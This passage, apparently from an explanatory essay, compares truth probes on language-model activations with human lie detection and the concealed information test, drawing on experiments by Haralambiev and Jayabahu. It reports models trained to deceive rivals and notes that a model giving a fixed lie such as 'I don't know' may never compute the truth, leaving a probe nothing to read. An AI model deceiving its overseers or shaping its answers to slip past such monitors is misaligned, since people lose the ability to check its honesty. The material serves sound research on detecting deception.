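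Because researchers can replay activations exactly, they can find out why a probe failed. Haralambiev showed that the Fanatic's score came from its particular words, and Jayabahu showed that two probes disagreed about a model whose weights had not changed. When a brain-scan classifier fails on a habitual liar, the cause could be weaker emotion, less effort, noise in the scan or differences between people's brains, and researchers can seldom tell which.

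Recording a model's activations exactly does not solve the problem of labels. Like Jayabahu's probe, a brain decoder trained only on honest answers could be detecting either what people know or what they are about to say, because the two are the same when people are honest. The remedy in both cases is to include deceptive answers for which someone knows the truth. Such answers are easy to label when the secret is a 0 or a 1, but hard to label when the question is whether a model intends to cheat on a future task.

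The distinction between emotional tests and knowledge tests is still useful, because a truth probe, like the concealed information test, tests for knowledge. A model's approval of its own deception should therefore not be enough to defeat the probe. Training to deceive need not defeat it either if the model has to work out the truth to say the opposite, as it did in Jayabahu's game.

A fixed lie is different because a model that has learned always to say "I don't know" does not need the truth to say it. Two of Jayabahu's models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret was. The probes could still read the secret, but it was written in the prompt. A model that has to recall or infer the truth may never do so before giving a fixed answer, and a truth probe would then have nothing to compare with the lie.
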